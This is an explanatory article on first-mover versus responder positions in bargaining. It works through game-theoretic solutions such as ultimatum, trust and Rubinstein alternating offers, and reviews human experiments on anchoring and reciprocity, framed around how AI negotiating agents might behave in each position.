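# Do AI assistants negotiate differently when they move first and when they respond?

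## What are the first mover and the responder, and what would self-interest make each do?

In a negotiation, or any game played in turns, the first mover acts before seeing what the other side will do, and the responder acts after seeing the first mover's action. In bargaining, the first mover is whoever makes the opening offer. Economists and psychologists have long studied how a party's position, meaning whether it moves first or responds, affects behaviour and results. A position can be worth money regardless of the player's character. It also bears on motive, since giving first differs from giving in return for a kindness.

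Large language models, the systems behind AI assistants, now act as both first mover and responder in real trades. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a bargaining agent on Xianyu, a Chinese online market for second-hand goods. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded the personal possessions of employees at the AI company Anthropic on their behalf, without human involvement during the negotiations. Self-interest alone recommends different conduct in each position, sometimes very different, so we need to work out what it predicts before asking whether an agent that behaves differently in the two has learned a different norm for each.

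### Position, role, knowledge and the last word

Suppose two AI assistants haggle over a used camera, one for its owner and the other for a buyer. The owner would rather keep the camera than sell it for less than $200, and the buyer would rather walk away than pay more than $300. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst prices they would accept. Any price between the two leaves both better off. A sale creates a total gain, or surplus, of $100, and the price determines how they divide it. At $260, the owner gains $60 and the buyer $40, so their surplus shares are 60% and 40%.

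Either role, buyer or seller, can go with either position, first mover or responder. The owner's assistant may post a price, or the buyer's assistant may write first and ask whether $220 would do. But a price tag is in effect a first offer, as Maaravi and Levy (2017) observe in *When your anchor sinks your boat*, so in shops and on property sites the seller usually moves first, while in an auction the buyers do. Someone who compares an assistant's results as a seller with its results as a buyer on a listings site is therefore comparing positions as well as roles.

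Either side may also know something the other doesn't. The owner may know that the camera's shutter sticks, or the buyer may be a dealer who knows what that camera sells for. One side may also have the last word, meaning it can make an offer that the other can only accept or reject. If the buyer's train leaves in five minutes, whoever makes the final offer before the buyer has to go has the last word, and that may not necessarily be the side that made the first offer.

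An experiment can separate the effects of position, role and information only if it varies them separately. Liang and Xu had language models from three companies bargain with one another over supply contracts. In their core design, the buyer opens in half of the conditions and the seller in the other half, so position does not depend on role. But only the buyer knows how strong demand will be in every condition, so comparing buyers with sellers in their data also compares informed agents with uninformed ones. The first-mover gap isolates the effect of position. It is the same agent's result when it opens minus its result when it responds, with its role and all else held fixed. If the owner's assistant gains $55 on average when it opens and $48 when it responds, its first-mover gap is $7.

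### Solving a game from its last move

Game theorists work out what a self-interested player would do by backward induction. They start at the last move, find the choice that gives that player the highest payoff, and assume the player will make it. They then do the same for the move before it, and so on back to the first move. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which each player's plan is still its best one from any point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. The method makes the strong assumptions that each player cares only about its own payoff, knows that the other does too, and makes no mistakes.

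In the dictator game, the first mover receives a sum, say $100, and decides how much of it to give to the other party. The other party is a responder in name only because it has no move, so a self-interested first mover keeps everything.

In the ultimatum game the other party gets a veto. The first mover proposes a split of a fixed sum, and the responder either accepts it or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced the game in 1982, and teachers often use it to illustrate backward induction, as EconPort's *Ultimatum Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, notes. The last move is the responder's. One dollar is better than nothing, so a self-interested responder accepts one dollar. The first mover foresees this and offers one dollar. (A responder who would get zero either way might accept zero as well, so there is a second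 solution, but it differs from this one by a single dollar.)

In the camera example, the owner's assistant would make an ultimatum of $299, and the buyer's assistant would make one of $201. Both assistants are in the same position and get 99% of the surplus, so the $98 difference in price comes from their different roles. Someone who looked only at the prices would see two very different negotiations.

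The trust game adds a gain from generosity. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe published it in 1995, and EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* sets out their rules. Two anonymous players receive $10 each. The first mover sends any part of its $10 to the responder, and the experimenters triple the amount sent. The responder then decides how much to return. A self-interested responder returns nothing, because it loses every dollar it returns. A self-interested first mover expects this and sends nothing, so both go home with $10. If the first mover had sent everything, the pair would have had $40 in total, twice as much, and could have left with $20 each. In the original experiment, however, 30 of the 32 first movers did send something.

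In the fourth game, the players play the prisoner's dilemma once, moving one after the other. Each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each earns R, the reward; if both defect, each earns P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, give the conditions that make this a dilemma: T exceeds R and P exceeds S, so defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but R exceeds P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

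The responder chooses after seeing what the first mover has done. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, it earns 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting if the first mover cooperated, and 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting if the first mover defected. A self-interested responder therefore defects in both cases. The first mover can predict this, so it expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it defects too. Each player earns 1, although both would have earned 3 if they had cooperated.

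Players who choose at the same moment reach the same bad result. The sequence matters because the responder can make its choice depend on the first mover's. A first mover who believes that the responder will answer cooperation with cooperation expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so self-interest is reason enough to cooperate. Self-interest can't explain why a responder would cooperate in a single encounter, since doing so lowers its payoff by 2 and brings no later benefit. Likewise, in the trust game, self-interest can explain sending money, which may bring a return, but not giving money back to a stranger one will never meet again.

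Akdeniz and van Veelen build a theory of human morality on this point. They argue that a player can gain overall from a disposition to act against self-interest at the last move, if others can tell that the player has it. Suppose a responder in the trust game is bound, by conscience or anything else, to return half of what arrives. A selfish first mover who knows this sends all $10 and gets $15 back. The responder finishes with $25, where a selfish responder would have finished with $10. In the ultimatum game, a selfish first mover offers $40 to a responder known to be bound to refuse anything less. Akdeniz and van Veelen stress that this second kind of commitment does nothing for the common good, because it only changes how a fixed sum is divided.

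In these two games, a self-interested responder can choose the better of its options without predicting what anyone else will do. A self-interested first mover has to guess how the responder will react, and its best opening move depends on that guess. In the ultimatum game, a purely selfish first mover might make a low offer if it expects the responder to accept, or a fair one if it expects a low offer to be rejected. Experiments have to be designed specifically to tell whether a fair offer comes from this kind of caution or from kindness.

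All this depends on the responder seeing the first move before choosing. Two assistants that each submit a sealed price for the camera are both first movers, even if one submits its price an hour after the other. *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2006) studies a game between these two cases, in which the first mover states a demand knowing only the probability that the other player will learn of it before choosing. If that probability is one, the first mover can issue an ultimatum, and if it is zero, the order of moves has no strategic effect.

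Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, finds that in theory the advantage of moving first disappears if the second player observes the first one's choice with even slight noise. The reasoning applies when each player chooses one action rather than randomizing. A second player who is sure what the first will do attributes any unexpected signal to noise and does not react to it, so the first player gains nothing by committing to an unexpected action.

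### Taking turns

Real haggling usually involves more than one offer, and the fifth game, alternating offers, models this. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum. The player who receives a proposal either accepts it, which ends the game, or rejects it and makes the next one. Both have a reason to settle early because they value money less the later they receive it. The discount factor measures how much value money keeps from one round to the next. With a factor of 0.9, a player values $100 in the next round the same as $90 now. A higher factor means a more patient player.

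In a version with two rounds, much can depend on who makes the last offer. Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, uses a sum of 100 and a discount factor of 0.25. If the responder rejects the opening offer, it makes the final one, which is an ultimatum, and can keep 99. Those 99 points are worth just under 25 to it at the start of the game, so the first mover offers 25 and keeps 75. Raising the factor to 0.9 shifts the advantage to the responder. Waiting is then worth about 89 to it, so the first mover has to offer 90 and keeps 10.

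Fu and colleagues use a three-stage game that Ochs and Roth first studied in 1989, in which two players divide 100 points. Player 1 proposes at stages one and three, and player 2 proposes at stage two. If they have not agreed after stage three, both get nothing. The discount factor is 0.6 for player 1 and 0.4 for player 2. The backward induction below ignores the single point that may be needed to break a tie.

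- **Stage three.** Player 1 makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and keeps all 100.
- **Stage two.** Player 1 can get 100 by waiting one round, and values that at 0.6 × 100 = 60. Player 2 has to match it, so player 2 offers 60 and keeps 40.
- **Stage one.** Player 2 can get 40 by waiting one round, and values that at 0.4 × 40 = 16. Player 1 therefore opens by offering 16, and player 2 accepts.

Player 1 ends with 84 points and player 2 with 16, in the first round. What each player could expect in the later stages determines this split, even though the game never reaches them. If the 100 points are the $100 gain from the camera, an owner's assistant acting as player 1 asks $284, and a buyer's assistant acting as player 1 bids $216. People in the laboratory offered player 2 close to 40 points.

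Player 1 leads by 68 points partly because it opens, but also because it is more patient and makes the last offer. Without the third stage, player 2 would make the final offer. It could then get 100 by waiting, which is worth 40 to it at the start, so player 1 would have to offer 40 and would keep 60 instead of 84. The value of position can be measured by comparing the same player in both positions. If the player with the factor of 0.6 responds and the player with 0.4 opens, the same steps give the responder 36. The more patient player therefore gets 84 as the opener and 36 as the responder, a first-mover gap of 48 points. The other 20 points of the lead came from patience. The 48 points still include the value of making the last offer, which the opener always does in a three-stage game.

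Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, removed the final round by letting the offers go on without limit. Backward induction then has no last round to start from, but the game can still be solved because it looks the same each time a given player proposes. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when player 1 proposes, y the share that player 2 keeps when player 2 proposes, and d1 and d2 their discount factors.

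When player 1 proposes, player 2 can refuse and keep y in the next round, which is worth d2·y now. Player 1 offers exactly that and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − d2·y

When player 2 proposes, the same reasoning applies with the players exchanged:

y = 1 − d1·x

Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − d2 + d1·d2·x, and solving for x gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

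With both factors at 0.9, the first mover's share is 0.1 divided by 0.19, or 52.6%, and the responder gets the other 47.4%. In the camera sale, the price would be about $253 if the owner's assistant moved first and about $247 if the buyer's did.

This derivation assumed that a player gets the same share each time it proposes. Ray's lecture notes *Binding Agreements I* (2006) give a short proof that no other outcome is possible. Consider the highest and lowest shares that each player could get as proposer in any subgame perfect equilibrium. Player 1 can get at least 1 − d2 × (player 2's highest share), because waiting is worth at most d2 times that share to player 2. Player 1 can get at most 1 − d2 × (player 2's lowest share), because waiting is worth at least d2 times that share to player 2. The same two limits hold for player 2 with the roles swapped. Substituting them shows that player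 1's highest and lowest shares both equal the formula above.

The proof depends on ruling out empty threats. Ray points out that if plans only had to be best replies to each other at the outset, any division could be an equilibrium, because both players could insist on it forever. Suppose they insist on 70 for one and 30 for the other. A player who expects 30 in the next round, and values it at 27 today, is better off accepting 28 today, so the threat to reject it is not credible.

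When the two players are equally patient, with the same discount factor d, the formula gives the proposer 1/(1 + d) and the responder d/(1 + d). The proposer's advantage is larger the more a round of delay reduces the value of a deal. As d approaches one, both shares approach a half. When d is zero, a deal in a later round is worth nothing, so the proposer takes everything, as in an ultimatum game.

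The formula also gives the first-mover gap. A responder gets its discount factor times the share it would have kept as proposer, so the gap is (1 − d1)(1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2). The gap is the same for both players because one player loses whatever the other gains by moving first. The table shows the percentage shares of the surplus for some pairs of discount factors.

| Agent's own factor | Other side's factor | Share when it opens | Share when it responds | First-mover gap, in points |
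|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6 | 47.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 78.9 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 93.8 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 9.4 |

Patience can matter far more than who moves first. Against an opponent with a factor of 0.9, an agent with a factor of 0.4 gets 15.6% even when it moves first, while an agent with a factor of 0.9 gets 47.4% even when it responds. Rubinstein also solved the case in which each round of delay takes a fixed amount from a player instead of a fraction of its share. In that case, the first proposer takes the whole pie if it loses less per round than the responder.

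A person's discount factor represents real impatience or the risk that the talks will break down, but an AI agent's is often a number in the prompt. Liang and Xu distinguish the "strategic patience" that a prompt tells the agent to apply from round to round from "economic patience", which depends on how much the firm or person it works for actually loses by waiting. A round of messages between two models takes seconds, so the two kinds of patience need not match. The owner of the camera may need the cash by Friday and still instruct the assistant to bargain as though there were no hurry. If the buyer's assistant treats that patience as real, the instruction may help the owner more than making the first offer would.

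### Deadlines

The three-stage game gave the first and the last word to the same player. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) introduced the reverse ultimatum game, which gives them to different players. A proposer offers a responder a share of 25 tokens. If the responder rejects the offer, the proposer may make another that is at least one token higher, or end the game with nothing for either player. Each player's share must stay above zero, so the highest possible offer is 24.

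If both players are self-interested, the proposer ends up with almost nothing, even though only it makes offers. The most it can offer is 24, so the responder accepts that offer. If the responder rejects anything lower, the proposer improves its offer, because a later deal would leave it at least one token, while no deal would leave both players with nothing. The responder knows this and holds out for 24.

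Then Gneezy and colleagues added a deadline. The proposer can now wait until the final second and offer one token, leaving the responder no time to hold out for more. This gives the proposer the last word and raises its predicted share from one token to 24, even though the same side opens and the sum is the same in both versions. The agreements people reached in the experiment moved in the predicted direction but stayed far from either extreme. An assistant that does well as an opener under a fixed limit on the number of messages may therefore owe its success to the limit.

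### When it pays to wait

So far we have assumed that both assistants know both reservation prices. Without that assumption, moving first has a new disadvantage, because the opening offer gives the responder information.

Maaravi and Levy start from the television series *Pawn Stars*, in which the owner of a pawn shop habitually asks the customer to name a price first. Suppose the owner of a camera has only a vague idea of its value and would ask $230. The buyer, a dealer who knows that such cameras fetch $300, would open at $250. Each side does better by letting the other go first. If the owner opens, the price is $20 lower than the dealer was going to offer. If the dealer opens, it is $20 higher than the owner would have asked.

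The usual advice to make the first offer rests on anchoring, the effect of an opening number on later offers and the final price. Maaravi and Levy argue that an opening number barely influences an expert who knows the market. An uninformed party who opens therefore gives up the chance to learn from the expert's offer and gets no anchoring effect in return. Anchoring plays no part in backward induction, because a player who calculates perfectly considers only the terms an opening number offers and the information it reveals.

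An opening offer can reveal what the first mover wants as well as how much they value the item. Suppose both sides want the camera handed over on Saturday. If the owner's assistant opens by proposing Saturday, the buyer's assistant can pretend that Saturday is inconvenient and ask for $10 off in return. Loschelder and colleagues (2014), in *The First-Mover Disadvantage*, argue that moving first backfires when the offer reveals a shared preference like this and the recipient is astute enough to use it.

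These examples depend on one side not understanding the situation; an owner who did would think harder before asking $230. But moving first can be a disadvantage even when neither player makes mistakes. *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987) shows this for two firms that choose how much to produce, one after the other. Ordinarily the leader gains by committing to a large output, which leads the follower to produce less. In Gal-Or's model, the leader also has private information about demand, which the follower can infer from the leader's output. A large output is a sign of strong demand, which encourages the follower to produce more as well. The leader therefore cuts its output to make demand look weak. The follower can still work out the true demand in almost every case, so the leader gives up output, usually without misleading the follower. Under a wide range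 of conditions, the follower ends up better off than the leader.

Whether it is better to move first or second may depend on how much more one side knows than the other. *First versus Second-Mover Advantage with Information Asymmetry* (Rasmusen and Yoon, 2010) considers firms that may enter a new market. A firm that knows only slightly more than its rival can gain by moving first and shutting the rival out. A firm that knows much more may prefer to wait, because its entry would show the rival where the profits are. The less-informed firm also wants to wait, to learn, and the result can be inefficient for everyone.

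In bargaining, an opener who doesn't know the other side's limit risks asking for too much or too little. Suppose the owner's assistant can make one final offer and knows only that the buyer's limit is either $300 or $220. Asking $300 gains the owner $100 if the limit is $300 and nothing otherwise, while asking $220 gains a certain $20. Asking $300 is better on average if the chance of a $300 limit is above one in five. Below that, the assistant asks $220, and a buyer who would have paid $300 saves $80. Osório (2020), in *On the first-offer dilemma in bargaining and negotiations*, finds the same tradeoff in a model where talks can continue after a refusal. An opener who strongly believes that the responder is of the tougher type makes a soft offer and may get less than it could have. An opener without that belief makes an aggressive offer and risks a costly delay.

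If only one offer is allowed, the owner's assistant would still rather make it than respond, because the responder to an ultimatum gets almost nothing. If talks can continue, moving first may be worth only a few points (5.3 when both discount factors are 0.9). An assistant that doesn't know the buyer's limit is high can easily lose more than that by asking too low a price, so private information can make it better to respond.

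In Liang and Xu's theoretical benchmark, a buyer and seller lose on average about 7% of their possible surplus to delay when the seller opens, and nothing when the buyer opens. The buyer resells a product and alone knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, which the seller thinks are equally likely. If the buyer opens, its offer signals which case holds, and fully rational players agree in the first round. If the seller opens, it has to screen the buyer by proposing a contract that a high-demand buyer will accept and a low-demand buyer will refuse. The low-demand buyer then makes a counteroffer in the second round.

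## How do people behave when they open and when they respond?

People in experiments depart from backward induction in both positions. First movers offer far more than the minimum a purely selfish responder would accept, and responders turn down money.

### Ultimatums and the fear of rejection

In the first ultimatum experiment, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published in 1982, each first mover had up to 10 German marks to divide. The 21 first movers offered 37% on average, according to the figures in Falk, and seven offered exactly half. When the same players played again a week later, the average offer was 32%, only two first movers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

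*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. First movers offered 40% of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. When the sum was larger, first movers offered a smaller share and responders rejected less often.

Responders' decisions depend heavily on the size of the offer. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*, report that people almost always accept offers of 40–50%, while acceptance drops quickly towards zero below 20%. They consider the rejections a bigger problem for standard theory than the generous offers, because a first mover may offer half for selfish reasons, while a responder who rejects 20% in a single anonymous encounter loses money and gets nothing for it. They also think responders reject substantial but unfair offers too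 often for mistakes and confusion to be the explanation.

Because responders behave this way, a first mover can earn more by offering more. Suppose responders always accept 40% and accept 20% half the time. A first mover who offers 40% keeps 60%, while one who offers 20% keeps 80% half the time, or 40% on average. Güth and Kocher note that, at the rejection rates seen in experiments, first movers earn the most by offering either an equal split or about 40%. A selfish first mover who understands responders therefore makes much the same offer as a fair-minded one.

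Forsythe and colleagues separated the two motives in 1994 by comparing the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the other party can't refuse. They were testing what *Social preferences across different populations* calls the "fairness hypothesis", that first movers make substantial offers because they want to be fair. If fairness were the whole explanation, removing the veto would not change how much people gave. When real money was at stake, people gave significantly less as dictators than they offered in ultimatums, and this held when the sum was doubled. The results of the unpaid versions did not replicate.

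In Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games, dictators gave away 28.3% on average, compared with the 40% that Oosterbeek and colleagues found for ultimatum offers. On this comparison, fear of rejection accounts for about 12 of the 40 points, or nearly a third of the average offer. The estimate is rough because the two averages come from different people playing for different sums under different instructions.

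The average also combines two groups of dictators. Only 64% gave anything, so those who did gave over 40% on average. The other 36% kept everything when the other player could not reject the split. In an ultimatum game, many of them would presumably have offered a respectable share, and an observer could not have told them from the rest.

How people become first movers also affects what they offer. Güth and Kocher describe experiments from the 1980s in which Güth and Tietz auctioned the two positions. People paid about twice as much to be the first mover as to be the responder, and the first movers then offered about a third of the sum, with hardly any equal splits. Hoffman and colleagues gave the first move to whoever did better in a quiz, which also made equal splits less common. People apparently feel entitled to use an advantage they have earned or paid for, and find an even split most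 attractive when they get both the money and the position by luck.

The way experimenters collect responders' decisions also affects both sides. Some use the strategy method, in which responders say in advance how they would reply to every possible offer, or name the lowest offer they would accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that first movers offer more under this method and that responders are less willing to accept. Responders may find it harder to refuse a real offer than a hypothetical one, although their meta-analysis can't establish the reason.

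### Counteroffers that cost money

In the alternating-offers game, a responder who dislikes an offer can make a counteroffer instead of ending the negotiation without a deal, and that counteroffer shows what the responder would have found acceptable.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton suspected in 1985 that the ultimatum game was a special case. They had people play a two-round game in which the sum shrank by 75% if the responder rejected the first offer, so in theory the first mover should get about three-quarters. In the first game, the most common opening demand was an even split. The experimenters then asked people who had been responders, and had seen how little they could gain by rejecting an offer, to open a second game. The most common demand moved close to the predicted three-quarters. According to Güth and Kocher, Binmore and colleagues concluded that outside one-round ultimatums, backward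 induction predicts behaviour reasonably well once people have had a little practice.

Ochs and Roth tested this more widely in 1989, varying the number of rounds and the two players' discount factors. Each person played a series of games against different opponents. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, first movers had a clear advantage, but the divisions did not closely match the predictions.

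Responders rejected about 16% of opening offers. In about four-fifths of those cases, they then made a counteroffer that would have given them less money than the offer they had refused.

This can happen, for example, in the three-stage game where player 1 has a discount factor of 0.6 and player 2 has one of 0.4. Suppose player 1 opens by offering 35 of the 100 points. Player 2 would need 87.5 points in the next round to do as well, but rejects the offer and proposes to keep 60 and give player 1 40. After discounting, both shares are worth 24 points (60 × 0.4 and 40 × 0.6). Player 2 gives up 11 points to get an equal split instead of one of 65 to 35.

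Someone who cared only about money would never make this counteroffer on purpose. It makes sense for someone who dislikes being behind or wants to punish a greedy opening offer. The game alone isn't enough to distinguish these motives, because the same counteroffer both equalises the payoffs and leaves the first mover 41 points worse off. A responder who has miscalculated how much they would lose by delaying might also make it.

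Later experiments, which Fu and colleagues review, have mostly found the same mixture of strategic and egalitarian behaviour. Weg and colleagues found in 1990 that most pairs agreed immediately, as theory predicts, but that rules of thumb based on equality explained the divisions better than the equilibrium did. Sonnegård found in 1996 that first movers behaved much the same however the experimenter had assigned the position, whereas earned positions do have an effect in ultimatum games. Stronger monetary incentives and a different framing did change first movers' behaviour.

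Heggedal and McKay (2024) compared three ways of making delay costly in the laboratory. In theory, the number of rounds and the discount factors should both matter a lot, but the number of rounds made no difference and the discount factors had only small and mixed effects. Players disagreed less often when the sum visibly shrank from round to round than under the other two procedures. So part of what looks like a preference about fairness may depend on how clearly people see the cost of refusing.

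### Opening offers as anchors

Most real negotiations have no fixed sequence of offers, and neither side knows the other's reservation price. Research on these negotiations has focused on anchoring.

In three influential experiments published in 2001, Galinsky and Mussweiler had pairs negotiate a price. Whichever side opened, buyer or seller, got the better result, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the responder focused on information inconsistent with that offer, whether it was the opener's alternatives to a deal, the opener's reservation price or the responder's own target.

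There are two common explanations of anchoring. One is that people start from the number they heard and adjust away from it, but stop at the first plausible value, which is usually too early. The other is that a high price makes people think of reasons the item might be worth it. For example, a buyer who hears $290 for the camera thinks of the sharp lens, while one who hears $210 thinks of the scratches.

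*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent meta-analysis, covering 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. It reports effects as g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A positive g in the table means a better result for the party that opened, or that opened more ambitiously.

| Comparison | Effect (g) | Number of effects | After correcting for publication bias |
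|---|---|---|---|
| Value gained by openers against responders | 0.42 | 80 | −0.13 to 0.32 |
| Link between size of first offer and value gained | 1.56 | 53 | 0.82 to 1.44 |
| Value gained by ambitious against moderate openers | 1.14 | 187 | 0.32 to 0.56 |
| Deals reached after ambitious against moderate openings | −0.42 | 13 | no sign of bias |
| Recipient's satisfaction after ambitious openings | −0.40 | 41 | −0.34 |

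The first row is the closest counterpart to a first-mover gap and the weakest of the economic benefits. Taken at face value, 0.42 means about six in ten negotiators gain from opening. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and with three of the four methods that produced a corrected estimate, the effect was so close to zero that it was no longer statistically significant. The true effect also varies a lot between settings. Petrowsky and colleagues estimate that 80% of true effects lie between −0.32 and 1.16, so moving first could easily hurt in some kinds of negotiation.

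The evidence that the size of an opening offer matters is stronger than the evidence that moving first matters. This makes sense if opening only gives a negotiator the chance to set an anchor, because a timid opener wastes that chance. Comparing openers with responders groups bold openers with timid ones, so the average effect can be small even if a bold opening has a large one.

The first three rows count only negotiations that ended in a deal, or counteroffers. The negotiation scholar Max Bazerman warns that leaving out failed talks has skewed some of the research, according to *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, an article from the Harvard Program on Negotiation. Suppose a moderate opening sells the camera nine times in ten, for $48 on average, while an ambitious one sells it only seven times in ten, for $60. The ambitious opening earns $12 more per completed sale, but across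 all talks it averages $42, against $43.20 for the moderate one. Bazerman adds that study participants may be keener to reach a deal than other negotiators, which would make ambitious openings look safer than they are.

Petrowsky and colleagues also ran two experiments to find out why ambitious openings have these effects. In one, 1,052 people acted as the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million and refused every counteroffer below its opening price. Higher openings produced higher counteroffers, even though three of the four prices were above the buyer's limit. Higher openings also made buyers expect the talks to fail and think worse of the relationship.

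The benefits and the harms seem to come from different reactions. The seller's perceived power accounted for 44% of the explained variation in buyers' final counteroffers, while anger accounted for 42% of the explained variation in how likely they thought a deal was. The two standard accounts of anchoring explained the results less well. Contrary to their predictions, buyers who faced higher prices reported thinking less about the plant's good points and felt they had moved further from the seller's number. Petrowsky and colleagues suggest that people may adjust too little without realizing it. The experimenters asked about these thoughts only after the last counteroffer, so the answers are weak evidence of what caused it.

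### When opening hurts

Anchoring helps an opener only if the number is good and the offer reveals nothing else. In experiments on the choice of number, Maaravi and Levy had an informed party negotiate with one that had no background information. They found that each did better when the other opened, as in the example of the dealer and the camera's owner.

Loschelder and colleagues compared opening offers that contained only issues on which the parties disagreed with offers that also revealed that both wanted the same outcome on one issue. They found the usual advantage of opening when the offer contained only disagreements. When it also revealed a shared preference, responders exploited that preference and gained the advantage instead. Responders who put their own gains first did this more than those who also cared about the other side's gains.

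On average, complexity seems to weaken the advantage of opening without reversing it, so these cases don't show that opening is a mistake whenever a negotiation involves several issues. Petrowsky and colleagues estimated the advantage at 0.48 where the parties' interests were purely opposed and at 0.28 where they could trade issues or shared a preference. The second estimate is not statistically distinguishable from either zero or the first.

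Anxiety can also make an opener's first offer worse. Maaravi and Heller (2021), in *Buyers, Maybe Moving Second Is Not That Bad After All*, connect low power and anxiety with inferior first offers by buyers. Buyers usually respond, and researchers have often advised them to move first, while practitioners often advise the opposite. If buyers find opening more uncomfortable than sellers do, the first-mover gap will differ between the two roles even for the same person and the same goods.

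Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial settings. Of the 374 effects in the meta-analysis, 366 came from laboratory experiments, classroom exercises or written scenarios. And 357 came from one-time encounters, where a seller who angers a buyer never has to deal with that buyer again.

### Moving earlier without being seen

In most of the experiments above, the responder both acts later and knows what the first mover did. To test whether acting later matters by itself, experimenters have to hide the first move from the responder. Game theory predicts that the order of moves then has no effect, as with the sealed prices for the camera.

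The order of moves sometimes affects people's choices even when the second player can't see the first move. Cooper and colleagues showed this in 1993 with a game in which two players gain only by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. Players who chose at the same time often failed to match. When they knew that one of them had gone first, but the second player couldn't see the choice, they tended to settle on the first player's favourite. Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and “Weak Link” Coordination Games*, tested an explanation called virtual observability, in which people act as though the later player could see the earlier move.

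An experiment compared three versions of the ultimatum game. In the first, the proposer chose first. In the second, the responder started by naming the lowest offer they would accept. In the third, both chose at once. Neither side saw the other's choice in any version. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) reports that proposers' offers were nearly identical in all three versions and that the order had a small effect on responders.

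Weber and colleagues found a clearer effect in a group game. Three players each chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and each player's pay depended on their own effort and the lowest effort in the group. If all three chose 7, everyone earned $1.30, but a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 got only 10 cents. Average effort was about one level higher when the players chose in a known order, again without seeing one another's choices.

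Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, reproduced this result and then challenged it. The groups had stayed together for several rounds, with the same person always going first and everyone learning the results after each round, so a first mover could lead by example from one round to the next. When Li reshuffled the groups each round, average effort began at 3.3 and fell to about 1.2. Only nine people took part in that treatment, but a simpler two-player game with 42 people and random partners showed no effect of order either. In another test with fixed groups, Li had the players choose simultaneously but labelled them first, second and last. The labels raised effort as much as a real sequence had.

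Capra and colleagues avoided the problem of repeated play by having 108 people make one decision in each of four games and showing them no results until the end. Two of the games were versions of the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim between 4 and 8 units for identical damaged goods. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gets an extra 1 and the higher claimant loses 1. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 4. When one player chose first and the other couldn't see that claim, first movers claimed 5.57 on average and second movers 6.14. Among first movers, 37% claimed the minimum, compared with 15% of second movers and 26% of people who chose simultaneously.

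Order made a difference, but in the opposite direction from what virtual observability predicts. A first mover who believes that the other player will see the claim and undercut it anyway should ask for 8. Capra and colleagues suggest that going first made people think more strategically, although their experiment did not measure reasoning directly.

They found no such effect in a modified trust game, in which one player invests and the other decides how much to return. Investors sent 1.94 of their 4 units when they chose first and 1.98 when they chose second. The other player returned an average of 5.52 units when the investor went first and 5.37 when the investor went second. This result fits Weber and colleagues' proposal that strong feelings about fairness leave little room for timing to matter in bargaining.

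Responders can reward a kind act or punish an unkind one only if they know about it. If people are more generous when they move second, even when the first move is hidden, their generosity can't be a reply to what the other party did. Experiments that hide the first move therefore show how much of the difference between first movers and responders comes from the order of moves alone. In bargaining and trust games, the order alone appears to explain very little of the difference in people's behavior, so it makes sense to look for the cause in what the responder has seen and what each side has the power to do.

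Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, kept the order of moves the same and varied whether the second player could see the first player's move. In both versions of their game, one person first named the smallest share of 12 euros they would accept, and another then proposed a division. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the other person got nothing. When the proposer couldn't see the minimum, the results were those of an ordinary ultimatum game. The proposer took the larger share, and the other person often rejected low offers.

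In the other version, the proposer saw the binding minimum before making an offer, which gave the advantage of moving first to the person who named the minimum. A self-interested person in that position would have demanded 10 euros and left the proposer with 2. Most asked for about half or slightly more, significantly less than proposers had kept for themselves when they had the same advantage. In the later rounds, almost no money was lost to failed deals. Chlaß and Miettinen compare four explanations, including inequality aversion and random error, and conclude that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit the behaviour best.

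## How can experiments tell altruism from reciprocity?

Someone who gives up money for a stranger may have any of several motives. Altruism means valuing the other party's payoff regardless of what that party has done. Reciprocity means rewarding kind acts and punishing unkind ones, at a cost to oneself. Inequity aversion means disliking unequal outcomes, however they arose. Economists model these motives as social preferences, meaning that a player cares about more than its own payoff. Different models often predict the same choice in a given position, so researchers can rarely tell the motives apart by observing people only as first movers or only as responders.

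### Five kinds of player in one game

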